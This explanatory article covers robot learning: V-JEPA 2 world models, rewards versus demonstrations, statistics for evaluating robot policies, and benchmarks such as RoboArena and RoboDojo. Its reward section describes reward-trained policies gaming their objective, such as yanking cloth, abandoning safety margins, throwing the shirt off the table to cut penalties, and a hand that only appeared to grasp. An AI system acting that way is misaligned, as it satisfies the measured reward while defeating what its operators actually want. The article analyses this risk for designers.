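Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks most learning should need neither demonstrations nor rewards. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, where he is building world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will develop. According to InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models*, his argument starts with the fact that an 18-month-old child understands gravity, cause and effect, and object permanence long before mastering language.

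The amount of available data also supports this view. Success labels give the shirt robot at most 18 bits an hour, while every frame from its cameras can serve as a prediction target. Video of other robots or of people can supply more targets without anyone labelling the outcomes.

Predicting every pixel would waste much of this effort, because no network can predict exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, and a robot rarely needs to know. LeCun's approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of the image instead. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to control robot arms.

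They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, about twice as much as Generalist used for GEN-1. The program hides parts of each clip, and the network predicts a description of the hidden parts by minimizing

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts missing, m marks where they were, and y is the full clip. E is the encoder, which turns video into a list of numbers, and P is the predictor. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that provides the target. The encoder could turn every video into the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless. The slow copy, which this loss can't change directly, helps prevent that.

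After this stage, the network can fill in missing video but has not learned what a robot's commands do. The researchers therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. For each quarter-second step, the predictor received the current image description, the gripper's state and the change in that state, then predicted the next image description. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no labels for the task, the reward or success. A team could therefore train this kind of model on recordings that would harm behaviour cloning.

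To make the robot act, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The software then plans as follows:

1. It samples many short sequences of movements.
2. The predictor estimates the image description that each sequence would lead to.
3. The software keeps the sequences whose predicted result is closest to the description of the goal image, and samples new ones similar to them.
4. After several repetitions, the robot carries out the first movement of the best plan, takes a new image and plans again.

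Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data. Without training for these tasks, the robots could reach a position, grasp an object, and pick it up and place it elsewhere. In three reaching tests, the gripper ended up within 4 cm of its goal. That accuracy is impressive for a robot with one uncalibrated camera in a new room, but far too low for inserting a USB plug. Each object-handling result is an average over only ten attempts.

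In the pick-and-place tests, people also had to specify more than the final result. The robot received three images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result. The software worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. So people decided that the robot should grasp the object before moving it, and how long each stage should take.

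An image is also an awkward way to specify a goal. A photograph of a folded shirt shows one particular shirt on one table, and the software measures distance to everything in the encoder's description of the photograph. Unless the encoder ignores a nearby mug, the mug affects that distance even though only the fold matters. The photograph also leaves out things that people care about, such as whether the robot stretched the collar while folding the shirt.

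World models from autumn 2026 address several of these limits. *JEPA Dots* (2026) presents one for robots that follow verbal instructions, so the user would not have to photograph the desired result. *H-JEPA* (2026) learns world models at several levels, which could let the software find its own intermediate goals. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a model that combines prediction with choosing actions. With all of them, someone still has to choose the instruction, image or demonstrations that show what the robot should do.

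Like Xiaomi's model, V-JEPA 2 still depends on people for its recordings. Human operators moved the arm in all 62 hours of robot video, and much of the internet video shows people doing things.

LeCun and Sutton therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton told Patel that an agent should learn a model of the world from everything it senses, and that reward is a small but crucial part of that model. He puts more weight on the agent learning from the results of its own actions, while V-JEPA 2 learns mostly from video of others. For a robot team, prediction is a good way to use large amounts of unlabelled video when robot data is scarce. A demonstration, a reward or a goal image can then direct the trained network toward a task.

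### What a developer gains and gives up

With a reward, a robot can become better at a task than the person who taught it. Liu and colleagues trained the power-plug policy with a deliberately inefficient demonstration of 99 steps, and the policy learned to finish in 54. This shows that the robot didn't just copy the path, but beating a poor demonstration is easier than beating a skilled operator. The T-shirt policy approached the speed of its expert operators, a harder test, but Amin and colleagues don't report that it overtook them. Go is still a much clearer case of a program surpassing its teachers, because AlphaZero invented strategies that changed how people play.

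Adding a reward gives the team less control over how the robot does the task. An operator who folds shirts avoids stretching the collar, banging the table and swinging the gripper towards a colleague, usually without thinking about it. The demonstrations include this care even if nobody wrote it down. The shirt-folding robot's reward covers only time and success, so yanking the cloth earns more reward if it saves two seconds and the shirt still looks folded.

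The same risk arises with a path planned to stay well clear of obstacles. Liu and colleagues recorded their demonstration with a safe margin, and the automatic help kept the robot near the demonstrated path early in training. Once that help stops, a reward for inserting the plug does nothing to maintain the margin.

If the penalty for failure is too small, reinforcement learning can train a robot to fail quickly. Suppose each step scores −1, a normal fold takes 6,000 steps, the penalty for failure is 1,000, and the attempt ends when the shirt hits the floor. A normal fold scores −6,000, but throwing the shirt off the table after two seconds (100 steps) scores −100 − 1,000 = −1,100, so reinforcement learning would favour throwing. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed the number of steps in the slowest acceptable success, which is why Amin and colleagues made theirs large.

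Even with a well-chosen penalty, a team must still decide what counts as success. When the researchers required the collar to be centred and facing up, the policy met this standard 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. A team can therefore change a robot's behaviour precisely by changing the label. But raters who overlook a fault may train the robot to produce it, as happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

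A team can limit how far the reward pulls a policy away from human habits. In a more general form of the earlier rule, an exponent β sets the strength of the preference for good actions:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) × P(positive | o, a)^β

In the shirt example, the sleeve grasp rises from 20% to 43% if β = 1, 69% if β = 2 and 98% if β = 5. Amin and colleagues found that high values of β could make the robot move too aggressively, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used moderate values, between 1.5 and 2.5, where it helped.

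Some requirements are too important to leave to this balance. The robot's low-level controller can limit speed and force regardless of what the policy requests, so the robot can't swing dangerously to fold faster. For less critical preferences, the team can subtract points for jerky movement or have raters fail any shirt with a stretched collar. Each addition restores some human control but gives the team another number or rule to get right.

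Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward over time, so that a small amount of human judgement could guide a large amount of practice. That would help with faults that users notice. To find faults that users miss, a team could compare the robot's speed, force and distance from obstacles with those in the original demonstrations, and have someone watch the successful attempts that differ most.

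## Testing a taught robot

A policy can predict its trainer's actions almost perfectly and still fail. For example, a policy folding a shirt could match the operator on 9,999 of 10,000 time steps but drop the shirt by opening a gripper on the other one. Its average error would still be tiny. Held-out demonstrations also don't show how the policy copes with its own mistakes. To find out whether teaching has worked, a team has to run the robot and count how often it succeeds.

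### What 20 trials can show

Suppose the robot folds 18 of 20 shirts. Its true success rate, the share it would fold over endless attempts in the same conditions, could be well above or below 90%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the range is 70% to 97%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 77% to 103%, and a rate above 100% is impossible. Even for 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit at only 83.2%.

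Comparing two policies takes many more trials. If their true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of trials each policy needs is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 80% and 90% | 200 |
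| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

If two policies with true success rates of 80% and 90% get 20 trials each, the worse one will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. Telling them apart requires about 200 trials per policy. For the shirt-folding robot, 200 full-length attempts would take 11 hours, not counting resets. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for differences smaller than 10 percentage points. With 100 trials, the confidence interval for each policy is still about ±10 points when its success rate is near 50%.

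A team comparing two policies can save trials by testing both from the same starting arrangements. Only arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better, so the number of trials needed depends on how common those arrangements are. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate, which is consistent with the policies getting different results on about 30% of arrangements.

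Testers who stop as soon as one policy looks better may mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. Sequential tests allow early stopping by requiring stronger evidence at each check. *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to scores with partial credit.

### Luck in training

A Wilson interval accounts only for chance variation in the tests of one trained policy. Training also involves chance, because the program starts from random numbers and shuffles the data, so the same demonstrations can produce better or worse policies.

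Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, report both kinds of variation. They teach a robot a hard task, such as inserting a rod, by recording the easier reverse task and playing the movement backwards. For four simulated tasks, they repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy 40 times.

On one task, picking up and placing a cylinder, the final policies from three training runs succeeded 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval for the first policy is 71% to 93%, which includes the other two scores. The three scores have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With 40 trials per policy, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 5.4 points even if the policies were equally good. These results are therefore no evidence that the training runs differed, although a real difference could easily go undetected with only three runs.

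The scores varied more partway through training. After the second of six rounds on a cube task, they were 95%, 75% and 85%. Equally good policies would differ this much only about 4% of the time, but with four tasks and six rounds there were 24 chances for it to happen.

If a team tests k training runs n times each, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(kn)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate between runs. Suppose σ is 5 points and p is 80%. Testing one run 200 times gives a standard error of 5.7 points, while testing five runs 40 times each gives 3.6. More trials of a single run could never bring it below 5. This matters for judging a teaching method. A team that only wants to know whether one particular policy is ready for use should spend all its trials on that policy.

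### Measures and how they mislead

A success rate means little without a time limit. Guo and colleagues found that a longer limit nearly closed the gap between skilled and unskilled operators on one task. The limit should be the same for every policy. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026) sets its time limits before any comparison and reports the success rate at each one, so nobody can pick the limit that favours a particular policy.

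Successes per hour, the measure that Amin and colleagues call throughput, combines speed and reliability:

3,600 × successes / total seconds

The total time has to include failed attempts and the time spent clearing up after them. *SuperSuit* (2026) counts timeouts, safety stops and resets. Timing only the successful attempts would favour a policy that finishes easy jobs quickly and fails at the rest.

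Throughput combines speed and reliability, so a robot can have higher throughput while failing far more often. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds at 90% of them produces 54 good results and 6 failures. One that makes 120 attempts an hour and succeeds at half produces 60 good results and 60 failures. The second has higher throughput but would be a worse choice for pouring coffee. In *HELP* (2026), a robot's throughput on a test-tube task rose from 14 to 20 successes an hour after one round of training and to 37 after another. Attempts became slower in the first round, so the first gain came from reliability alone. Teams should therefore also report the success rate and the time per attempt.

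Interventions per hour measure how much help a robot needs, but the count also depends on the supervisor. Suppose a robot makes ten serious mistakes an hour and the supervisor catches nine. A month later, the robot makes twelve, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches only six. Recorded interventions have fallen by a third even though the robot has got worse. A slower robot may also need less help per hour because it attempts less.

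*Habilis-β* (2026) makes the count of interventions depend less on someone watching the robot. Its robots typically work continuously for an hour, and the researchers record an intervention whenever a task exceeds its time limit or an operator stops the robot. The time limit detects a stuck robot even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't detect a badly folded shirt, so someone should also inspect the finished work. An hour is also a short test. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs help three times an hour on average will still need none in about 1 hour out of 20.

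In a continuous run, one failed job can cause the next to fail, for instance when a dropped shirt blocks the basket. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns that treating these jobs as independent underestimates the uncertainty. It recommends counting whole runs or accounting for the dependence.

The same problem affects tests in new places. Suppose a team makes 25 attempts in each of eight kitchens. If attempts in the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 attempts are worth only

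200 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 34

independent ones. More kitchens would help much more than more attempts in each. The choice of kitchens matters as well, because a "new" kitchen with the same counter and lighting is hardly a test. The tests for hidden cues, such as swapping two objects, can show whether a policy relies on a familiar layout.

To test a claim that anyone can teach the robot, a team needs new trainers, preferably people who didn't build the system. *Smooth Operator* had 18 participants, which is many for this field, but three of them were authors and each task had only 6 to 12 people. To test a teaching method, a team could train a separate policy on each person's data and treat the number of people, not the number of robot attempts, as the sample size.

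### Large evaluations

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) set a high standard for testing. The researchers pretrained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained them further on single tasks, and compared them with policies that learned each task from scratch. They ran 1,800 real-robot trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. An evaluator ran all the policies from each starting arrangement in random order, without knowing which was which, and restored the scene each time by matching the camera view to a reference image.

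Pretrained policies did better overall. At setting a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the task data beat one trained from scratch on all of it. Results for single tasks were less clear. In simulation, with about 200 trials per policy on each task, pretraining led to a statistically clear improvement on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, but on 10 of 16 under altered conditions.

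Other reviewers rechecked about 27% of the real-robot recordings and disagreed with the original success label in 2.3% of cases. The researchers made tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the rates themselves. Toyota was testing its own policies, but the blind trials make favouritism an unlikely explanation for the result. Toyota's intervals do not account for chance variation in training.

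*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing across seven universities. Evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two unidentified policies in turn, and said which did better. The simplest way to rank policies from these votes is to use the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to pairs of video clips, replacing each clip's total reward with a policy's skill level. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because evaluators learn nothing about either policy from a task that is impossible for both.

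RoboArena used 612 comparisons to rank seven policies. Its ranking was closer to that of an exhaustive test than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks. However, the exhaustive test used the same scenes and evaluators as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage. The method also doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to use.

By July 2026, RoboArena had grown to 3,883 sessions, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Backlist's *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026) records that the benchmark's maintainers had reported evidence of manipulation a month earlier and changed their procedures. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left assigned comparisons unfinished. A team that recognises its own policy can shift the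 ranking in its favour by abandoning comparisons it is losing. The leaderboard now marks policies with few results.

Two evaluations from July 2026 again used fixed tasks. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) tested low-cost arms, and *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of two-armed robot. The π0.5 model came first in both.

| | ArmnetBench | RoboDojo (real robots) |
|---|---|---|
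| Policies | 7 | 10 |
| Tasks | 12 | 18 |
| Demonstrations per task | 50 | 100 |
| Trials per policy and task | About 30 | 10 |
| Success rate of π0.5 (%) | 47.6 | 12.8 |
| Success rate of the runner-up (%) | 35.1 | 7.2 |

The same model did almost four times as well in one evaluation as in the other, with half as many demonstrations per task. A success rate therefore measures only how well a policy does on particular tasks under particular rules. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers for routinely treating it as a measure of general ability.

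Expert operators completed every RoboDojo task by controlling the same robots remotely, so the hardware doesn't explain the policies' low scores. These operators each had over 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, so they set a very high standard for comparison. Three evaluators scored each trial without knowing which policy they were watching. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times for three of the policies, overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points.

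A policy's score can also drop sharply when the scene changes. In RoboDojo's simulated tests, one leading policy scored 22.0 out of 100 in standard scenes and 1.6 when the researchers varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects.

*ArmnetBench v0.1* has more trials per task but looser controls. Operators decided when to end a failing attempt, some objects wore out, and one camera was misaligned for every policy except one. π0.5 leads by enough that these faults probably don't change the winner, but they could change the order of policies with similar scores.

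### People behind the robot

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show who is controlling the robot, so viewers can easily mistake a demonstration of the hardware for evidence of a learned skill. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt, then added that it couldn't yet do this autonomously.

Some companies openly sell remote control as part of the service. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gatsby, a robot cleaning service in San Francisco, cleaned an American home using an operator in Mexico. Encord, which records training data, plans a centre whose operators will take over when customers' robots get stuck. Remote control can be a sensible way to run a robot safely, but customers should know that a person may be watching through its cameras, and investors should know how much labour each job requires.

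A robot is harder to judge when an operator controls it for only part of a task. If the operator steers for 12 seconds of a four-minute fold, the robot is autonomous 95% of the time. But if the fold would have failed without that help, the robot's unaided success rate on such folds is zero. A team should therefore report how many attempts succeed without help, not just the share of time the robot runs without it.

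Video editing can make a robot look more reliable than it is, even when nobody is controlling it. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good take in ten.

A report on a taught robot should disclose:

- the number of successes and attempts for each task, including aborted attempts, as Nvidia does with totals like 112/420 on its RoboLab leaderboard
- the time limit, the definition of success, and whether the people scoring knew which policy they were watching
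- the number of training runs, and how the team chose the version it tested
- the number of trainers and demonstrations, and the hours of human work, including resets and discarded recordings
- which objects, places and people were new to the policy, and how many of each there were
- every takeover, remote command and manual reset during the test, with the rule for stepping in
- for a video, its playback speed, any cuts and the number of takes.

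Recordings of every attempt would let outsiders check most of this, but they are still rare. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), which describes the release of 3,718 labelled episodes from the ArmnetBench project, compared eight other real-robot benchmarks and found that none had published its attempts as a labelled collection.
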